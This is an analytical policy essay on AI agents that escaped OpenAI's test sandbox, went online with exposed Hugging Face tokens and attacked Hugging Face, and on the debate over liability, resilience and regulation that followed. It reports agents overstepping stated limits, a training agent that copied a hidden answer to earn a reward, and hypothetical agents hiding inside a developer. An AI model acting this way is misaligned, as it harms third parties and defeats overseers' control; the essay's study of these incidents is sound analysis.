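The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes a related view but is less critical of OpenAI. The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some systems have so many interacting parts that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee. If the parts are also tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly causes the next, operators cannot intervene in time. He called accidents in such systems "normal"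 because even flawless management will not prevent all of them.

If that is true of AI testing, Khlaaf is wrong to think good practice would have been enough. However, the July incident looks only partly like one of Perrow's accidents. Several separate circumstances combined in a way that nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected, but the parts were not tightly coupled. More than six weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the attack, so staff had plenty of time to intervene.

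The foundation's recommendation draws on an older accident. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it copy itself far too often. Within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network, and slowed many of them to a halt. System administrators who happened to know one another improvised a defence overnight.

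The worm led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, not a ban on such experiments. CERT gave victims somewhere to call and helped experts share what they knew. It was officially announced five weeks after the worm and started with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took about another 15 years, mainly because strangers had to learn to trust one another with sensitive information.

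The foundation wants similar teams for AI agents and fears that banning whole categories of experiment would stifle progress without making anyone safer. It treats accidents like July's as chances to learn without much harm, since malicious attackers will not publish their methods afterwards. It also concedes that there isn't time to take 15 years again.

Learning from accidents works when people can survive them, as they survived the Morris worm. But Perrow himself suggested that society might redesign or abandon systems whose worst accident would be catastrophic. The foundation acknowledges this and disagrees with him. Someone who shares Krueger's fears could accept everything Perrow wrote about accidents and use it to argue for a shutdown.

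### Why the agents tried to get out

The main reply to the engineering view is that a lapse in containment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. Buckley's open-gate analogy has the same weakness. A dog doesn't know that the park is off limits, but some of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was off limits and carried on.

Newport answers that a hacking test is designed to make agents break into servers. But OpenAI's agents had behaved this way on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it could not reach. It tried to get online by exploiting the package store, and failed. On 26 May, during research that was also unrelated to hacking, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed, and set up their own relay on Hugging Face's website to reach the internet.

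Training had encouraged some of this behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, copied the hidden original into its answer and received a reward. OpenAI itself calls the July attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario".

Salvaggio would say this strengthens the case for human responsibility, because people chose what to reward. That is true, but it changes what "engineering failure" means. Khlaaf's "basics" cover the sandbox much better than the training. Engineers know how to give each agent its own credentials, but they don't yet know how to train a highly capable model that never cheats when a task is impossible. OpenAI says some cheats still slip through despite constant effort.

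OpenAI's figures on its product safeguards can support either view. A 100-fold drop in attacks on infrastructure suggests that clear instructions and better tooling can prevent most such attacks. But the tendency remains in the model, so other people's safety depends on every operator using those safeguards. The figure comes from preliminary experiments and describes how far the rate "can" drop, so that level of protection is not guaranteed.

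#### Häggström's reply

Häggström answered Buckley in *Going rogue*, soon after the Live Science article appeared. He accepts most of the article's facts, including that the models kept the goal OpenAI had given them, but he objects to the comfort that readers may take from "didn't go rogue". In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it causes a catastrophe by pursuing that goal. If "didn't go rogue" also describes that AI, the phrase is not a reason to feel safe.

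This shows that an AI with "no agenda of its own" can still be dangerous, but Buckley hardly denies that. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, Buckley says the July incident "feels different" from earlier uses of AI in hacking because the model treated the internet as one more obstacle to its goal. Häggström and Buckley seem to disagree mostly about which word will mislead readers. The paperclip machine is also far more powerful than anything OpenAI was testing, so the thought experiment cannot show how close such a catastrophe is.

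Häggström is more dismissive of robotics professor Hedvig Kjellström's suggestion that what happened in July might have been a publicity stunt. In his view, people who were sure that agents could never act outside their users' intentions are now calling the evidence lies. He also rejects the argument that there is little to fear because several similar incidents have passed without disaster, and asks how long it will be before agents hack hospitals or banks.

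### A careless company as part of the danger

Negligence may be one of the ways control fails, although it is often presented as the alternative to a loss of control. Cotra's forecast of a hidden deployment depends on the quality of each company's security. The engineering critics have unintentionally supplied some of her best evidence, because her argument about security looks stronger if OpenAI could restart its tests after the warnings of May and June.

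Some people who worry about catastrophic risk criticize OpenAI as harshly as Khlaaf does. OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A critic in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* faults the company for writing "could" instead of "should", and argues that nobody can dismiss models messaging each other or going online without permission.

Companies also have reasons to keep cutting corners. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, says that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their developers train them otherwise. He adds that competition gives a company little incentive to impose safety controls on its own. David Robinson, who recently left a job in the industry, says in an interview quoted in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026)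 that AI companies still do safety work too much like start-ups.

This weakens the reassuring version of the engineering view, that the problem behind the July incidents is solved because OpenAI has fixed its sandbox. That fix does nothing to prevent similar failures at other companies in a hurry. It also counts against the more fatalistic forecasts, because laws, insurance and courts have long been used to reduce carelessness.

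### Liability, security standards and outside investigation

If companies caused these incidents, the natural policy is to make them pay for the damage, hold them to security standards and let outsiders investigate, none of which requires a forecast about superintelligence.

Ferguson thinks the FTC should use its existing powers before Congress writes new laws. He told members of Congress that the agency prefers to "address problems as they arise", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. In Austin he suggested that the agency's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that reportedly covers how they control agents and handle consumers' data. METR's researchers helped produce the only independent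 report on the July attack, and investigating METR may discourage others from volunteering for such work.

Ferguson's view of liability is narrower than the tool comparison suggests. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. That case concerned customers' use of a product, while OpenAI was running its own agents. But if a court applied a similar test to OpenAI, the warnings of May and June would matter a great deal in deciding what the company knew or had reason to know.

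Existing US law may not cover rogue agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. Morris released the worm on purpose, but nobody at OpenAI intended to break into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped for agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents. Someone who favours lawsuits therefore has a good reason to support at least one new statute, such as the SAFE draft's rule on harm to third parties.

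Liability also works best for harm that a company can afford to pay for. Hugging Face could plausibly recover the cost of rebuilding its servers. After a catastrophe, the company responsible might be bankrupt and the victims might be impossible to compensate, so other rules are needed to prevent catastrophes.

Bloomberg's editors propose that Congress consider confidential reporting of serious incidents and require outside audits of security standards and test environments for models with advanced hacking abilities. They also want Congress to clarify who is liable for harm caused by autonomous systems, perhaps with legal protection for responsible researchers. An auditor could have checked for most of the weaknesses in July's test, including the shared credential and the route through the package store, without settling whether the agents had motives.

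Outside investigation is the least developed of these measures. OpenAI decided what Wijk and colleagues could examine in August. That month, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company demanding more details, according to CyberScoop. Haldar's comparison with crash reports implies that AI developers should not set the scope of investigations into their own incidents, just as aircraft manufacturers do not set the scope of crash inquiries.

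Treating agents as defective products can lead to much stricter policy than this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, wants companies to withdraw open-ended agents with internet access until they can fix them, as a carmaker would recall cars with bad brakes. This would affect far more products than a power to block individual dangerous models. Marcus bases his argument on incidents that have already happened.

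## The case for resilience instead of restrictions on AI developers

Marcus would take open-ended agents off the market until companies can fix them. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral researcher there, would instead put most of the effort into making hospitals, power grids, software and other likely targets harder to damage and quicker to recover. They first set out their reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

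"AI as Normal Technology" counts even electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. The paper describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and argues that this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. It accepts that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but argues that people can prevent capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Many safety researchers are pessimistic about preventing this, so they concentrate on alignment, which would keep even a very powerful system from acting against human interests.

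### Control between two extremes

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a range of ways to control AI. At one extreme, a company trusts the model to make its own safety decisions. At the other, a person must approve every action, and either that person starts approving actions without really checking them or the company loses out to a less careful competitor.

Most of their suggestions fall in between and come from older fields of engineering. Auditors can test a system before anyone relies on it, and monitoring tools can alert a person when something unusual happens. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically at a preset limit. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or have a simpler and more reliable AI system monitor a more capable one.

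The PocketOS deletion illustrates how such measures can limit harm without anyone knowing why an agent acted as it did. Least privilege would have kept the agent away from the token it used, and a reversible delete command would have saved the data even after the agent used the token.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also expect developers to catch a system that follows instructions too literally long before anyone trusts it with important decisions. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, they argue, its makers would immediately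 shut it down and redesign it.

The events of July count against that prediction. OpenAI's agents had been breaking the equivalent of traffic laws since May, but the company restarted its tests. It shut the models down only after they had attacked another company.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor developed their case against restrictions in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay predates the July incident. It deals mainly with people misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons and barely discusses agents that act against their developer's wishes.

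They define an extraordinary intervention by three marks:

1. It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has caused or demonstrated it.
2. It restricts people or companies that are not directly responsible for the harm.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification must be. The justification must also be stronger if there is a less restrictive way to deal with the same risk.

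The export controls that the Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models in June have all three marks to some degree. Officials could cite a demonstrated weakness but no reported attack. The controls burdened Anthropic and its customers instead of anyone misusing the models, and the department imposed them without new legislation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard leads to a different conclusion about the July attack. OpenAI launched the agents, so a rule about how OpenAI runs its tests would restrict the party responsible. If Congress passed the rule, it would not bypass normal lawmaking. It would hardly be precautionary, because the harm has already happened once. By this standard, compulsory security rules for developers' tests are fairly ordinary. The ban on superintelligence proposed by Sanders and Casar would still be highly precautionary, even if Congress passed it in the usual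 way.

### Why they expect restrictions to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" to mean attempts to keep powerful AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

They argue in the May essay that AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The core techniques are well known, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most advanced ones. To hold back dangerous capabilities for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then online access to capable commercial models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. A breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and the damage would be greater if society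 had not prepared in the meantime.

Their other comparison is with encryption. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed a back door for itself and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. This history is a good warning about banning tools that defenders need, although encryption software, unlike a rogue AI agent, does not break into other people's computers on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that restrictions have not always been rolled back. For example, Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

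They do not reject every measure aimed at developers. They consider export controls on chips modest and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time to prepare.

Open models lag only briefly behind closed ones. This is a strong argument against restrictions meant to prevent misuse, since a criminal who cannot get a capability this spring may have it by autumn. It is a weaker argument against restrictions meant to prevent loss of control, because a rule that prevents agents from escaping during OpenAI's tests is useful even if a rival has an equally capable model six months later. But fixing OpenAI's security is not enough, because other organisations will soon be able to run agents as capable as those of July, perhaps with worse precautions.

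### What resilience would involve

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that society can absorb new methods of attack comes from cybersecurity. For years, programs called fuzzers have searched for software flaws by feeding in huge numbers of unusual inputs, far more than a person could try. They are freely available, and they became a standard tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

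The adjustment involved some harm. In the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that government action on security could plausibly have reduced the harm in that period. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth either.

They want experts to use AI to probe the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids, small businesses and government systems, many of which cannot do this for themselves. Bug bounties, which pay people to report flaws, should cover more than technology companies' products. They also recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders and tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. Trusted experts should look for gaps in these defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used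 AI.

In the 2025 essay they had sorted resilience policies into four groups and considered what would happen if their view of AI turned out to be wrong:

| Kind of policy | Examples | If AI becomes much harder to control than they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Still helps |
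| Direct defences | Early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and power over it more widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

They hope that people with very different views can agree on the first three groups. They recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously, while governments get better at changing course if AI develops differently than expected. Someone who shares Cotra's fears could accept the first three and reject the fourth.

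### Thompson's objection

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the "normal technology" essay one of the best and wisest he has read on AI. He agrees that the economy has so far responded to AI as it would to a normal technology, but he asks what happens if the theory is wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets". An AI system that could build its own successor would have no precedent among the technologies that Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to.

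Thompson also worries that AI develops abilities even its makers do not anticipate, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay replying to him. He points to hacking and biological weapons and expects dangers in many other fields to follow quickly. He argues that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

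This objection is strongest for unexpected attacks. A hospital can prepare for an attack somebody has thought of, but a new kind of attack may come before anyone has developed a defence against it. Early warning systems and backups help with some unexpected attacks, but not all.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Thompson never specifies the restrictions he has in mind. They think anyone who cannot say where restrictions would end should expect growing demands for them as AI improves. That complaint was fair in May, but it has less force now that Congress has drafts naming the powers and the officials who would hold them.

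The two sides are closer on what would make AI abnormal. On 13 July, three days before the public heard of the Hugging Face attack, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" in *What will be left for us to work on?*, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example.

### What they changed after July

The incidents changed Kapoor and Narayanan's minds on some points. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is developing and testing a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

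The second admission matters most for their theory. In 2025 they thought the risks came mainly from how people deploy AI, but most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

They now want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. They also call for research into controlling more capable agents, usable tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies to make sure staff use those tools. They think standards for how AI companies run themselves should be a key way to manage the pace of frontier AI development.

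They agree with security experts that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think those methods will be enough for future agents without much more investment. They would put additional money into control before alignment. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes an earlier version of this position, which held that control is enough without alignment. The July attack gives some support to both sides. Ordinary controls could have stopped it, but controls also have to keep working against agents that try to defeat them with more skill.

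Kapoor and Narayanan also find some support for their expectation that dangers will emerge gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did. Cotra draws the opposite lesson from the agents' poor concealment, since the next agents may be better at it.

In late September Narayanan wrote that people need not approve every task in AI research but must be involved at enough points to oversee the whole process. That oversight can break down under full recursive self-improvement, which he called "arguably a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power, superintelligence or a threshold of harm.

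That is a considerable step towards restricting developers, because a rule against closing the loop would be precautionary. Narayanan still doubts that such a loop would produce superintelligence, and thinks the bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. But his preferred target is close to Amodei's speed limits and to the SAFE draft's power to require human oversight of AI research. It differs from the Sanders–Casar bill, which targets superintelligence, and from Anthropic's leaked bill, which uses a threshold of harm.

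### A failure that starts inside a developer

Resilience worked reasonably well in the summer's incidents. Hugging Face rebuilt what the agents had damaged, and a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code from AISI's test. In each case, someone outside the organisation running the agents noticed a problem and could respond.

If AI agents were running hidden inside an AI company, outsiders might see no sign of them. Better security at a hospital would not find the agents or stop them from tampering with the company's next model. Restoring backups would not help much if the agents had altered them.

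Defences outside the developer could still limit what such agents gained. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is most useful here, because agents that controlled a developer's computers would still have to get past banks, armies and grid operators. But those institutions are adopting AI too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than safeguards can keep up. If a grid operator relied on models from the compromised developer, its defences might fail along with the developer's.

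Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that when many applications depend on one model, a single flaw can expose them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. More competition among models would reduce that risk, but it would not reveal agents hiding inside one of the competitors.

Resilience elsewhere therefore cannot replace controls inside the company. Voluntary controls depend on the same companies whose caution Narayanan and Kapoor admit they overestimated, and compulsory ones are restrictions on developers, though milder than the nonproliferation measures the two opposed in May. Their case for putting resilience first is convincing for misuse, but resilience works against loss of control only alongside rules for developers.

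### Why governments have neglected resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little of what they recommend. A president can restrict a few AI companies with a single order, but resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to improve their defences. The May essay describes the US government as poor at this kind of work after decades of adding procedures and points at which someone can block a decision.

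Little had changed by November, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They called resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI and said it "must become central".

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). That could pay for a lot of security work, but a foundation cannot require a power company to accept help or a hospital to fix its software.

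This neglect seriously weakens their argument, because a policy that governments never carry out is no alternative to restrictions. But Congress has not passed any of the restrictions either, and a licensing system would also need a competent agency to run it.

Slow progress on resilience is also a reason to want more time. *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, lists developing security measures among the uses for that time. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who treat slowing AI as the main way to keep society safe, but their criticism is compatible with slowing it as one measure among several. A delay of even a few months would be more useful if hospitals and grid operators used it to fix their systems.

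### Where the two camps agree

Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency, auditing and safe harbors as measures that both camps support but the federal government has not yet acted on. A safe harbor protects researchers from legal action when they test a company's systems in good faith. Both camps have more reason to want these measures after the events of July, because OpenAI could set the scope of the only outside inquiry.

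They also agree that somebody should watch for recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, where success is harder to check than on a coding task. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The group will repeat the tests with newer models, hoping for early warning if the agents improve.

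## The charge that the warnings serve the companies that make them

Some of the best-known warnings about losing control of AI come from people who sell it, which makes critics on both the right and the left suspicious. Their main charge is regulatory capture, where regulation ends up serving the firms it regulates, for instance by keeping out rivals.

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls such pleas remarkable because most businesses fight limits on competition, and concludes that "maybe we should believe them." Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) replied that the companies may just want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors." An established company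 can gain from a rule that costs its smaller rivals more, so asking for regulation does not prove that a company is sincere.

### Sacks's challenge to the companies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still helps lead the president's science and technology council. He has made this charge since at least October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

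In March he conceded that Anthropic's motives might be ideological but still called the result regulatory capture, because big companies would gain "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026). On this version of the charge, the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic even if he sincerely believes his warnings.

Sacks answered Amodei's first pacing essay on 13 September. He wrote that if the companies fear superintelligence, the easiest solution is for them to "agree not to build it" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies, and he objects to replacing liability with an approval process. He also told them to stop pretending they need antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

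The challenge is fair up to a point. A company that thinks its next product could be catastrophic can stop work on it without asking anyone. But if it stops alone, a less careful rival may build the product instead.

Agreeing to stop is also legally risky. Within a week of Sacks's reply, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Sacks was recommending something close to what the consumers say is illegal.

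Antitrust law may be less of an obstacle than the companies suggest. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they already have several ways to work together on safety. The worry about a cartel is also reasonable, because if rivals all slow down together, each can spend less on competing without losing customers to the others. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging". Permission only to share safety tests, or to observe a common waiting period under government supervision, would be much harder to abuse than a broad exemption.

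Sacks also has an objection that would matter even if the warnings were correct. In August he wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considers it "too powerful to centralize", according to Fortune (2026). He predicted that "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, would delay new models and handicap the United States against China. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, and cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop must follow more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic. That answers the complaint about regulation in general, but not the fear of concentrating powerful AI in a few approved companies.

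### Trump, Vance and the sceptics of alarm

On 14 September, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference. Trump said of the warnings, "The whole thing is a hoax" (Scribner, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, 2026). He also called efforts to slow AI politically motivated or a Chinese scheme (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026).

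Vice President JD Vance was more careful that day. He acknowledged risks but felt "a little bit weird" about so many AI companies "begging the government to regulate them", and suspected "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He did not name a company or explain what it might gain, so little in the remark can be checked.

Huang had offered a more specific explanation the week before, when he asked about fears over cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". But he also told AI companies to pause or pace their work if they feel out of control, and praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a whistleblower who thinks Anthropic is developing AI too quickly.

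Critics on the left have made similar arguments. In *AI Companies Want Government to Save Their Business Model—Not Humanity* (2026), Willies finds it suspicious that companies which spent years racing ahead want restraints just as their financial and legal troubles are growing. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions".

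Some people went further and called the attack on Hugging Face a marketing stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes one who wrote that reports of agents leaving notes for later versions were "basically a marketing pitch for their models". Platformer calls this ridiculous, since OpenAI's agents had hacked a partner without the company noticing for days and the police were involved. The columnist discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, but the reply does not depend on trusting the columnist. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and OpenAI later had to explain why its staff had let the tests continue after several warnings, which makes a marketing stunt unlikely.

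A company can still get some benefit from a real accident by presenting it as proof of how capable its models are. Platformer doubts that this benefit would outweigh the harm of admitting that a product may attack other companies. It probably wouldn't among business customers deciding whether to let an agent into their systems.

### Whether the proposals look like capture

Outsiders can't observe Amodei's motives directly, but they can check the charge against Anthropic's proposals. If the company wanted regulatory capture, its proposals would likely burden rivals and open models more than Anthropic, override stricter state laws and cost the company little.

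Sacks replied to the November essay that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half.

But Anthropic's June framework for legislation would have exempted that start-up. It would have required testing only for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations whose developers had $500 million in AI revenue or spent $1 billion on AI research, according to Digital Applied (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, a similar state law, also use a $500 million revenue threshold. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of complying, and legislators should ask them how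 much they spend on it. Even so, a company trying to crush start-ups would have little reason to include these thresholds.

Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large rival starting from nothing. That fits the capture theory, but it also fits a company that adopted the practices because it believed in them and now wants everyone to do the same.

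Amodei's position on open models is better evidence of a commercial interest. He denies wanting to ban them and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His policy would require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, which Forkast argues would favour established companies. Safety is one reason to treat open models strictly, because a developer can suspend a criminal's account on a closed model but cannot take back an open one. Amodei also wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. This crackdown would protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators and has much less to do with agents escaping control.

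#### Public proposals and a confidential draft

Anthropic's record on state law does not clearly support either view. According to The Decoder, it was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before the bill became law. At the time, Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". The charge is hard to disprove if supporting state laws and overriding them both count as regulatory capture. A critic could answer that Anthropic used state laws to push Congress towards a single federal one. Clark did say that the company would have preferred a federal standard.

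Comparing Anthropic's public proposals with the draft bill it was privately showing to members of Congress is more revealing. The Decoder summarised the June framework, and Mowshowitz quotes the November principles at length.

| Issue | June framework (public) | Draft bill (leaked in October) | November principles (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Override them only with a federal regime at least as strict | Override some of them | Leave states free to go further in most areas |
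| Blocking a model | Government can block risky models | Government must first prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court | Government can block training or release |
| Evaluators | No financial ties to the developer; a system to rate and assign them | Developers can pay them if the fee does not depend on the result | Embedded in the company with employee-like access |

The confidential draft was the most lenient toward developers when it came to blocking models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

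This is the best evidence for the charge. But Anthropic may have been guessing what this Congress would pass, which would explain a weak bill without any wish to keep out rivals. Either way, legislators should judge the company by its drafts, because a private draft is usually a better guide to what a company will settle for than an essay meant for the public.

The November principles also answer Sacks on liability. Amodei says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from being sued, but he wants a developer to be liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. On this point, Anthropic is asking for a milder rule than the EU's. From 9 December, the EU will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim will not have to prove carelessness.

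### What the warnings have cost the companies

In mid-September, AI companies seemed to be giving up nothing by calling for a slowdown. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had named a model it would delay. Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. The delay is a real sacrifice, but a small one if the AI Futures Project is right that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't check that without knowing what the company would otherwise have earned.

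Anthropic's share price also does not establish whether the warnings serve the company. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and within a week its shares had fallen below the offer price, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December, four days after Amodei's essay, they were about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article. The price shows only that calling for restraint did not frighten shareholders away. Investors may have expected the proposed rules to protect Anthropic from competitors, thought the delay too short to matter, or been reacting to something else.

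The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are harder to explain as part of a company's strategy. Notebookcheck reported that they signed by name, and they work for competing companies. Many presumably own shares in their employers, though, and they risk little by asking for tools that might one day slow AI. Coxon took a bigger risk by criticising Anthropic openly. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic also believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. A company trying to win customers or please investors would hardly want its staff to think that.

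### The interests on the other side

Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot. In late July it set up the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members promised to share open tools for protecting software and agents. More than 40 organisations joined, including Microsoft, the security company CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. Platformer describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safety tools while officials consider restricting those models.

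The alliance's supporters had a good example in Hugging Face. While under attack, it could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, because the Trump administration had made both companies limit those models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. It had to use Chinese open models instead. Hugging Face's difficulty was real, even though Nvidia would profit if more organisations ran open models on its chips.

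An Nvidia-led coalition also published a letter defending open models. The coalition conceded that developers cannot control a model after releasing it and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". The admission is more convincing than the rest of the letter because it weakens the coalition's case. OpenAI signed the letter, although it had reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models.

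Investors have interests too. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* turns the capture charge on Sacks, who made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Investors in start-ups can expect to gain when those companies face fewer rules. But Sacks also wants product liability to discipline developers, which could be expensive for start-ups.

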